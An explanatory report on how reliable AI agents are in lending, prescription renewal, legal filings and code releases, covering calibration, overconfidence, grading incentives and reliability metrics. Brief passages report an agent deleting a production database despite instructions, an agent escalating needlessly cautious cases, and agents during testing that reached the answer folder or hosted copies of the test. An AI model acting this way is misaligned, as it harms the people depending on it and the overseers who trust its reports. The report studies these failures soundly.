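# Reliability of AI agents making consequential decisions in finance, clinical assessment, law and code deployment

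## What AI agents decide in the four fields and what counts as reliable

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) to plan steps and carry them out through tools such as databases, browsers, payment systems or code repositories. Banks use agents to prepare loan decisions, a company in Utah uses one to renew prescriptions, a law firm in England uses one to bring debt claims, and software teams use them to write and release code. An error in these fields can lose someone money, harm their health, deprive them of a legal right or take down a system that other people depend on. Researchers who study the reliability of agents examine how often such errors happen, whether anyone can foresee them, how bad they are and what catches them.

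### From chatbot to agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, the agent it describes plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it finishes or needs a person. Anthropic gives the example of filing receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the vendor and the amount, picks a category and submits the expense. If the company's system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent can ask whether it may look up the expense policy and then try again, even though nobody scripted those steps.

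According to Anthropic, four parts together determine what an agent does: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (the files, websites and systems the agent can access). Two banks could therefore run the same model and have very different agents if one lets it read credit files and the other lets it pay out loans.

Lenders automated decisions long before language models. The industry newsletter Cobalt Intelligence, in *New model risk guidance skips agentic AI*, distinguishes an automated rule, which fires when a condition holds, from an agent, which receives a goal and works out the steps. Those steps range from retrieving documents and running models to resolving exceptions and drafting the underwriting memo, which makes the case for or against a loan. Much of the difference lies in the exceptions, because an agent improvises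 when it meets a case that a rule's writers did not foresee, while the rule gives its mechanical answer or stops.

Definitions differ on how much independence a system needs to count as an agent. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for the US brokerage regulator FINRA, describes agents as systems that complete tasks without human intervention. However, most AI agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and autonomy scales.

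### Four levels of delegation

Scales of automation predate AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs every action, while an observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency stop.

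A shorter scale, based on who takes the last step before something changes in the world, is enough for the four fields. An agent that *advises* gives information or a recommendation, and a person does the work. An agent that *drafts* produces the document or code, which a person edits, signs and sends. An agent that *acts after approval* carries out an action once a person has agreed to it. An agent that *acts alone* needs no prior approval, though a person may be watching. Engineers call a system human-in-the-loop when a person approves each output or action before it takes effect, and human-on-the-loop when a person watches the agent work and can step in.

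In loan decisions, agents work mostly at the drafting level, at least in corporate banking. Marcus Chromik, speaking about Deutsche Bank in McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, names financial analysis and the assessment of business-model risk among the first uses considered there. Both are parts of a credit review, so an agent that writes them influences the loan decision without making it. Vendors want to go further. Abrigo (2026), which sells software to lenders, announced a platform in July 2026 that runs from underwriting through closing to servicing "while maintaining human oversight", but that phrase could describe almost any level on the scale.

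The prescription renewal agent's level of autonomy rises in planned phases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic to use an agent to renew 192 listed drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agent verifies the patient's identity, reads a photo of the pill bottle or label, checks it against a prescription database, and asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms and other medicines. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, so the agent acts only after approval. From then on the agent acts alone, and physicians review its decisions afterwards, checking every decision for the next 1,000 patients and then a sample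 of 5–10% each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it started. It describes the second phase as a check of a 10% sample, which is much less checking than the agreement sets out. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills, and that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt. In March, the *JAMA Health Forum* article *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had already called the system an autonomous agent, even though a doctor was still signing every renewal.

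The clearest case for court filings is Garfield.Law. *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised the firm to provide legal services in England and Wales. The firm's system helps small businesses recover unpaid debts. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm*, it checks whether the claim is still in time and legally sufficient, writes the letters that must precede a lawsuit, drafts and submits the claim form, and prepares the bundle of documents for trial. The client approves each step, so the system belongs in the "acts after approval" category. It cannot propose case law because the regulator regards invented precedents as a high risk.

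A production release puts new code onto the systems that customers use. The agent's level of autonomy in this field can change from one session to the next. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. In that mode, an agent with access to the deployment tools can release code without a person approving it. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. Claude Code users can make that move by changing a setting, whereas in Utah it requires an agreement with the state.

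The same study has the best available data on how much people delegate to agents overall. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field, including finance, made up more than a few percent. These figures cover one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude classified the calls. It had no access to reviews that happened later inside a customer's own system, and it could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

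### What makes an action consequential

A consequential action is one that changes someone's money, health, legal position or running systems and is hard or impossible to undo. Most agent actions don't meet this definition. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But this percentage can understate the risk because it counts every call equally. A lending agent might read two hundred documents before making the one call that pays out the money.

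How consequential an action is depends on how severe an error would be, whether anyone can reverse it, and how long the error takes to show up. The four tasks differ on all three.

| Task | What a bad error costs | Can anyone undo it? | Time before it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decision | A business goes without finance, or the bank loses what it lent | The bank can reconsider a refusal but may never recover money it has paid out | Months or years; a wrong refusal may never show |
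| Prescription renewal | Anything from nothing to a life-threatening bleed | The patient can stop the drug, but injury may remain | Days to months |
| Court filing | A lost claim, or an order to pay costs | Courts allow many corrections; a missed limitation deadline usually ends the claim | Days or weeks, once the court or the opponent reads it |
| Production release | Anything from a broken button to lost customer data | The team can restore old code in minutes, but deleted data only from a backup | Minutes for a crash, months for a hidden security flaw |

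The severity of an error varies as much within a task as between tasks. Utah's list of permitted drugs includes vitamin E and the blood thinner apixaban, and the same agent handles both. Errors also accumulate when they are discovered late. A release that crashes a website gets attention at once, but an agent could misread company accounts in the same way across a year of loans before the first borrower misses a payment. The bank learns even less from wrong refusals, because it does not find out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

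### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of tasks an agent gets right. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent performs, and how bad its failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) takes these four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and car safety, where engineers ask whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can detect when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures cause. The paper treats all four as independent of capability, so a modest system can be highly reliable within its limits.

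If two prescription-renewal agents each decide 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, they may still need different amounts of supervision. If the first agent's 100 errors all concern patients with kidney disease, a clinic that knows this can send those patients to a doctor and let the agent handle the rest. If the second agent's errors follow no pattern, catching them all requires reading all 1,000 decisions. The second agent may still save time while a doctor approves each renewal, because it gathers the history and does the paperwork. But if doctors only check a sample of 5–10% afterwards, they should expect to see five to ten of the 100 errors, and by then the patients have the pills. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. An agent therefore needs to be more reliable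 as its level of delegation rises.

In the first five months of the Utah pilot, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare. Where the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors also disagree with one another, so the remaining cases are not all errors. Before doctors stop signing renewals, the company would need to know which ones a doctor would question, and these percentages don't identify them.

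Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. An agent that never erred would be reliable by definition, but rising accuracy has not yet made agents reliable.

### Assurance, validation and governance gaps

Assurance means the tests, reviews, limits and monitoring that give evidence a system is fit for its use. In Utah it includes the physicians' reviews, the closed list of drugs, monthly reports to the state and an attack on the system by outside testers. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in a status update in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents, but that the testers had found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse. The office had no robust evidence of benefits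 yet.

Validation is narrower and means that people independent of the builders test whether the system suits its intended use. Banks have long practised it. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance assigned the work mainly to staff who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the outcome. Its 2026 replacement, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for critical analysis by objective experts and warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if misapplied. According to a summary of the new text by the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal news site, banks usually validate a model before first use and again afterwards. The Utah figures do not meet the banking standard for validation because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since begun an independent review.

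A governance gap is a consequential use that no rule covers, or that a rule covers without enforcement, evidence or a responsible person. *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, excludes generative and agentic AI on the ground that they are novel and change rapidly. The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that drafts the whole underwriting memo. Even for the models it covers, it sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will face no supervisory criticism. Other banking and consumer law still applies to the loan, and the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of agents. Garfield.Law is better covered in one respect, because the SRA holds named solicitors responsible for everything its system produces.

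### The claim to be tested

One claim is that agents in all four fields fail by giving confident outputs on unfamiliar cases. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, case differs from the cases used in training or testing in a way that affects the right answer. Examples include a borrower in a line of business that did not exist when the lender assembled its test loans, or a patient on two drugs that are rarely taken together. If the claim is right, errors in each field should cluster on such cases, and agents should be at least as confident on them as on familiar ones.

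Not all failures seem to come from overconfidence on unusual cases. When Rabanser and colleagues ran agents through simulated customer-service requests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which looks more like poor arithmetic than an unusual case. They also cite an agent from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Ruppert lists acting beyond one's authority as a separate risk from lacking knowledge of the field. In Utah, physicians judged the agent overly cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated instead of renewing.

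If the claim is right, all four fields mainly need a way to detect unfamiliar cases and agents that abstain, which means declining to answer or act so that someone else decides. But arithmetic errors call for ordinary software checks, and an agent that oversteps its authority needs tighter permissions, however familiar the case.

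## Why models are confidently wrong on unfamiliar cases

A language model is confidently wrong when its answer is false but neither the wording nor the probabilities behind it indicate uncertainty. Research from 2025 and 2026 traces the errors and the excess confidence largely to different stages of training. The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text by processing a very large collection of it. Much of the excess confidence comes from post-training, when developers turn the model into an assistant by showing it example answers and rewarding good ones.

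### From past text to a wrong answer

A pretrained model writes one word at a time, picking from the words it rates as likely to come next. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that the model predicts plausible continuations instead of retrieving verified facts, and that its knowledge stops at a fixed cutoff date. The most plausible continuation is usually correct when a case resembles many others in the training text. If the case differs in a way that matters, the model still answers as it would for the cases that look similar, and the answer can be wrong.

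Suppose a court shortens the deadline for answering a claim from 28 days to 21. Thousands of older documents give 28 days, so a model that relies on memory will probably write 28. The letter will still read well, because grammar, legal vocabulary and a competent solicitor's tone recur throughout the training text and the model has learned them well. Its fluency is therefore almost no evidence that the deadline is right.

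A chatbot's mistake ends there unless the user acts on it. An agent goes on to calculate the filing date from the 28 days, enter it in a calendar, tell the client there is time to spare and put the task behind more urgent work, all of which would be sensible if the 28 days were correct.

An agent that rereads its own work may not catch the mistake either. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, both as the model's own earlier statements and as the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the answers attributed to themselves, depending on how the researchers asked for their confidence. The experiment used single questions, so how far the effect builds up over a long task is unknown. The researchers found that they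 could reduce the overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it was to be right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect errors from a model even when its training text contains none. They compare writing statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can sort them by accepting those whose probability exceeds a cut-off. They prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting.

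The paper's main example is birthdays. No pattern connects a person's name to a date, so a model can't infer a birthday it hasn't seen in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The calculation uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of a sample that consists of items seen only once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

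The proof applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model that consistently gave likely statements too much probability could lower its training error by scaling those probabilities down. A system can escape the bound by answering only from a fixed list and declining everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research for general readers, therefore rejects the common view that such errors are inevitable.

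### Four kinds of unfamiliar case

Training text contains little about rare cases, such as an unusual combination of drugs, so a model has little information to base an answer on and may guess. Asking the same question several times can reveal a guess. When Kalai and his co-authors asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong, even though they had asked it to answer only if it knew.

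Repeating the question is much less likely to expose a changed rule. In the court deadline example, the old rule is well documented, so the model would probably give the same wrong answer every time. The theorem about one-off facts doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the training text is correct, and the old documents, though correct when written, are now out of date. An agent can avoid the error by looking up the current rule, but it has to do so even when its remembered answer seems reliable.

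Neither a larger model nor a better search tool can find a convention that nobody has written down. For example, a software team may have a rule against releasing code on payroll day, or a bank's credit officers may know that one client's overdraft every spring is harmless. The agent will instead follow the usual practice elsewhere, which may be excellent. Someone who knows the convention has to tell the agent, but may not realise that it needs saying.

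An agent can also fail to notice that it lacks information about the case itself. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 test in which three chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek proposed "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A careful human assistant would have asked where the user had seen the letters, but none of the chatbots did. Similarly, an agent can read every page of a medical file correctly, fail to notice that there is no kidney test, and treat the patient as someone with healthy kidneys.

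Researchers can create this last kind of unfamiliarity on purpose. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) took questions that come with source documents and removed two documents at random from each. When a removed document held part of the answer, the model had to rely on what it remembered from training. A bank or clinic could similarly test an agent by deleting a page from old files and counting how often the agent asks for the missing page.

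### Why grading rewards a guess

A model that lacks an answer could say so. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead because developers judge them by tests on which guessing pays. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c.

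Answering beats declining when this is greater than zero, which happens when

p > c / (1 + c).

If wrong answers cost nothing, the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which is a slip.)

Most tests deduct no points for wrong answers. Of ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. SWE-bench, a test of software repair, gives a faulty patch the same score as an admission that the model could not fix the problem.

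The 2026 version of the paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never declined. Applying different penalties to these results gives the following scores per 100 questions.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
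|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| 1 | above 50% | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| 3 | above 75% | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini overtakes it once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about a twelfth of the credit for a right one. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped declining to answer and scored 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. So o4-mini's original lead came from its readiness to guess rather than better knowledge.

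The same incentive discourages developers from fixing the problem. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model generated two answers, judged whether they agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. This cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, which would lower its leaderboard rank. But when scoring subtracted 1 point for each error, the safeguard raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52. The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and decline to answer when the stakes are high.

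Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined more often as the announced penalty rose, but stating the penalty did not make them cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

Real decisions often involve steeper penalties than these. If a lender earns $3,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $57,000 on one that fails, a wrong approval costs 19 times what a right one earns, and the confidence threshold for approval is 95%. If referring the case to a person costs $300, the threshold falls only to 94.5%. An agent built on a model that developers selected for accuracy starts from a threshold near zero. The experiments show which models and safeguards a scoring rule favours, but they do not show that developers who changed their tests would end up with more cautious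 models. The argument also explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but it explains less well why the model sounds certain, since a model could guess and add that it is only 30% confident.

### The signal of doubt inside a model

An agent can decline the right cases only if something inside the model differs between its right and wrong answers. The most detailed evidence comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options, at first with no option to decline. It answered 63.7% correctly. They measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option, corrected for overconfidence using a separate set of 1,000 questions.

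This confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen right answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless signal.

The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer. GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. The less confident it had been in the first round, the more likely it was to decline, and at about 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or decline. Confidence predicted declining about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or subject matter did. The instructions encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

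Declining raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered only to 69.1%. An AUROC of 0.90 implies that its accuracy would have been above 80% if it had kept only the 43% of its first-round answers in which it was most confident. The model thus had more information about its own errors than it used when deciding whether to decline, and a developer who can read the probabilities directly may do better than one who asks the model to decide.

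To test whether confidence affects a model's decision to decline a question or is only correlated with it, Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence signal inside Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They couldn't use GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to its internal activity. The researchers compared Gemma's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference as Gemma answered new questions. Gemma declined to answer 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting.

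However, Gemma's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, with an AUROC of only 0.62. The experiment shows that a model can act on something like a feeling of certainty that only weakly predicts whether its answer is right. The models also differed widely in how readily they declined to answer. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of questions, too few to analyse.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other models in the study are not current leaders either. The 2026 tests by Kalai and colleagues covered GPT-5 and its contemporaries, which adjusted to the stated stakes but answered too often. Those tests examined only the models' behaviour, not their internal workings. Neither study sorted its questions by unfamiliarity, so a signal that works on trivia could still fail when a rule has changed and everything the model remembers supports the wrong answer.

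### What post-training does to confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on a standard set of exam questions before and after post-training. Post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but they also raised calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 15.8 points. Most of that increase came from the training, and only 2.7 points came from the chat format. The increase varied widely between models. Calibration error rose from 6 to 11 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 6 to 42 in the smallest Gemma model.

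Reinforcement learning, one stage of post-training, rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, applied it to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested the trained model on competition mathematics. Average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, and their measure of overconfidence, which counts only cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

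Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why such confidence might carry over to unfamiliar cases. If training rewards only correct answers, a model gets the highest reward on a question by putting all its probability on one correct answer. Its probabilities change smoothly as its input changes, so it will be almost as confident on nearly identical questions. But the right answer can change abruptly. For example, moving one date in a debt claim by a day can put a valid claim out of time while barely changing the model's input. The proof describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach, and it covers only cases close to the training examples.

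Rewarding only correctness also gives the model no incentive to report its confidence honestly. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, whatever confidence the model states. Tan and colleagues place this reward at the overconfident end of the range they study. One alternative gives a reward of 1 − (1 − s)² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one, where s is the stated confidence. The expected reward is highest when s equals p, so the model scores best when its answers are accurate and its stated confidence is honest.

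Several groups have reduced miscalibration by changing the reward used in training. Ma and colleagues gave separate rewards for the answer and for the stated confidence, and cut Qwen3-8B's average calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 while keeping the accuracy gains of ordinary training. They argue that separate rewards are necessary because, in an overconfident model, training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that improved both at once in two small mathematics models, so the conflict may depend on how developers combine the two goals.

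These results suggest that overconfidence is not built into language models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes it to developers improving what they measure and generally not measuring calibration. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem in seconds, but lenders find out whether a decision was right late or not at all, which leaves little data to train on.

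A model with inflated confidence may still rank its answers usefully. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three training methods on mathematics and measured confidence before, during and after the model's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence signal after the reasoning, for choosing among several finished answers. On-policy distillation, in which a stronger model gives feedback on a weaker model's own attempts, gave the best signal before the reasoning. An agent that must decide whether to start a task needs the early signal, while one that drafts a memo and then decides whether to submit it can use the later one.

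### Testing the claim against a rival explanation

To test whether agents make more errors on unfamiliar cases without becoming less confident, an evaluator would sort the cases by familiarity before the agent sees them, using features such as the date of the governing rule or the number of similar cases in the test set. Sorting them afterwards by which ones the agent got wrong would make the result circular. The evaluator would then compare error rates and average confidence across the groups, and check that the unfamiliar cases were not simply harder.

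Suppose an agent is wrong on 5% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and its average confidence is 94% on both. That would support the claim that models are confidently wrong on unfamiliar cases. If its average confidence fell to 70% on the unfamiliar cases, it would match the agent's accuracy there, and the claim would be false for that agent despite its higher error rate. If it fell only to 85%, the agent would still be overconfident, but a reviewer could use the drop to pick out doubtful cases. If errors were equally common in both groups, unfamiliarity would not be the main problem.

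*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that even models trained specifically for calibration remain overconfident when test questions differ from the training questions. Its proposed method, which also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning, improved calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar question sets. This is some evidence that models are confidently wrong on unfamiliar cases, but the study tested question answering, so it does not establish the same pattern for agents that lend, prescribe, file legal documents or release code.

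A rival explanation is that many confident errors are misreadings of ordinary material. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains 2 or 3 Ds, though it contains one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error mainly to models processing text in chunks of several letters instead of letter by letter. Invented references are a more serious example. Published works usually appear many times in the training text, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so the theory that models err on facts they encountered only once predicts few errors here. Yet models have often made up references, which the researchers think may be because neural networks are poor at storing exact titles.

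The calibration studies also fit the rival explanation that models are overconfident on ordinary material too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found large overconfidence on one of the most widely used sets of exam questions in the field, and Ma and colleagues found it on well-known mathematics competitions. If that explanation is right, a collection of confident errors on strange cases proves little, because a similar collection of ordinary cases might contain just as many. Reports of failures tend to make this worse, since an agent that misses an exotic exception is more interesting to write about than one that reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet.

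The two explanations can both be true of the same agent, and an investigator can often tell which one applies to a given error. If the agent had all the information it needed, a second reading or a better model should correct the mistake. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before answering, counts the Ds correctly, and Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier model was more at fault than the unfamiliarity of the question. If the agent lacked a fact, such as a new deadline or a team's unwritten rule, the error should disappear only when someone supplies it.

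## How an agent's reliability is measured

A language model's output varies from run to run on identical input, so an agent that fails a case may get it right on a rerun even though nobody has fixed anything. One success or failure is therefore weak evidence about the next attempt. Yet most benchmark scores come from a single run of each task in fixed conditions, according to Rabanser and colleagues, whose study is the main attempt so far to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. They measure four dimensions of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) with twelve scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

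### The two benchmarks

The researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and each has one short answer that a program can check. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up the booking, and changes flights or issues refunds under a written policy. A program then compares the airline's database with the state it should be in.

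τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but an earlier audit found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on τ-bench explains that some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's own policy forbids cancelling. An agent that followed the policy lost the point, and if it was confident, it also looked overconfident. Calibration scores improved noticeably once the researchers dropped the faulty tasks. A bank that tests an agent against its own past decisions will have the same problem wherever a past decision was wrong.

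According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, agents tested on GAIA had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and in many cases they went straight to websites that hosted copies of the test. The researchers fixed both problems before producing the final results.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. The researchers then repeated the tasks with new wording, failing tools and altered data formats. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they had GPT-4o check the records of the runs for broken rules.

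### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent succeeds or fails on the same tasks every time. If p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task, the score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task solved in 80% of runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. With five runs there are only three possible scores.

| Successful runs out of five | Outcome consistency |
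|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Two agents with 80% accuracy can therefore have very different scores. An agent that solves the same 80 of 100 tasks on every run scores 1, while an agent that solves each of the 100 tasks in four runs out of five scores 0.36. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA.

(The study's preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed. Consistency figures from before the correction are not comparable with the final ones.)

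An agent that consistently fails can get as high an overall reliability score as one that consistently succeeds, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on GAIA lists two agents that both score 0.82, one with 76.2% accuracy and the other with 25.7%.

Three other scores compare the kinds of action the agent takes from run to run, their order, and the time and money it uses. Agents chose similar actions each time, but the order varied much more. This matters little to a customer who gets the right refund, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit. Time and money varied too, especially on GAIA, where the number of steps depends on what the agent finds on the web.

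### Robustness

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers tested three kinds of change.

The wording test used five GPT-4o paraphrases of each task, written in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. In one, "according to the most recent census data available" became "latest census pls". Agents differed most on this test. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its accuracy, falling from 68.5% to about 53%. Rewording lowered accuracy less on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline request allows only a few sensible sequences of actions, whereas a misread research question can send the agent to the wrong websites for the rest of the task.

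Altered data formats, such as a new date style or renamed fields, had little effect on most agents. Failing tools also had little effect, but that test may have been less demanding than its fault rate suggests. The researchers triggered a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, on 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the testing software retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a fault would reach the agent on only about 2% of calls.

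The changes used to test robustness, such as rewording a question, don't alter the right answer, but the differences in an unfamiliar case do. A high robustness score is therefore no evidence against the claim that agents are confidently wrong on unfamiliar cases. If a filing deadline has changed, for example, an agent could answer every rewording of a question about it consistently and still give the old date.

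### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

To score calibration, the researchers sorted an agent's attempts into ten bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of successes:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of attempts in band b and N is the total.

Discrimination is the AUROC reported above for GPT-4o and Gemma, calculated over all pairs of one success and one failure:

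discrimination = (pairs with the success higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Princeton University's *Methodology* page describes giving half credit for ties, so an agent with the same confidence on everything scores 0.5, no better than chance.

The Brier score combines the two. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)².

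Suppose three agents each assess ten loan files and get seven right. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| Confidence on the 7 right files | Confidence on the 3 wrong files | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 95% | 30% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The agent that states 70% on every file is perfectly calibrated because it gets 70% of them right. But it states the same confidence for its three errors as for its correct answers, so a reviewer has to read all ten files to find them. The other agent states 95% on the files it gets right and 85% on the three it gets wrong, so it is badly overconfident about its errors. A reviewer who knew this pattern could still accept everything above 90% and read only three files. The two agents have almost identical Brier scores, although only the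 second agent's confidence helps the reviewer find the errors. Since the study uses the Brier score alone as its overall measure of predictability, anyone choosing a threshold for handing cases to a person needs to look at discrimination separately.

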